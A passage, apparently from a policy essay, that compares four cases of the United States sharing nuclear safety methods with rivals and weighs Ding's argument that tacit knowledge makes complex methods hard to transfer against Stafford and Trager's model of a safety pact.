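| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Earlier explanations focused on the political cost of helping a rival and the risk of spreading weapons technology. Ding argues that the complexity of the technology matters too. To pass on a complex method, scientists have to share tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by working together and can't easily write down. They have to cooperate closely to build enough trust to do this without revealing weapons secrets.

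Stafford and Trager's model leaves out this difficulty. If Ding is right, a leader could want to share a safety method but be unable to. A pact covering complex technology would then need years of contact between the two sides' scientists before the first useful transfer. That delay matters because the laggard gives up its research at the start.

The United States was the giver in all four cases, so they cannot separate the effect of trust between scientists from that of relations between governments. The United States had political reasons to work with Russia after the Cold War that it did not have with Pakistan after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998. Good relations are a less likely explanation for the Soviet case, which includes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That case suggests that even bitter rivals can share safety knowledge when the method is simple enough to explain without revealing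 much else.
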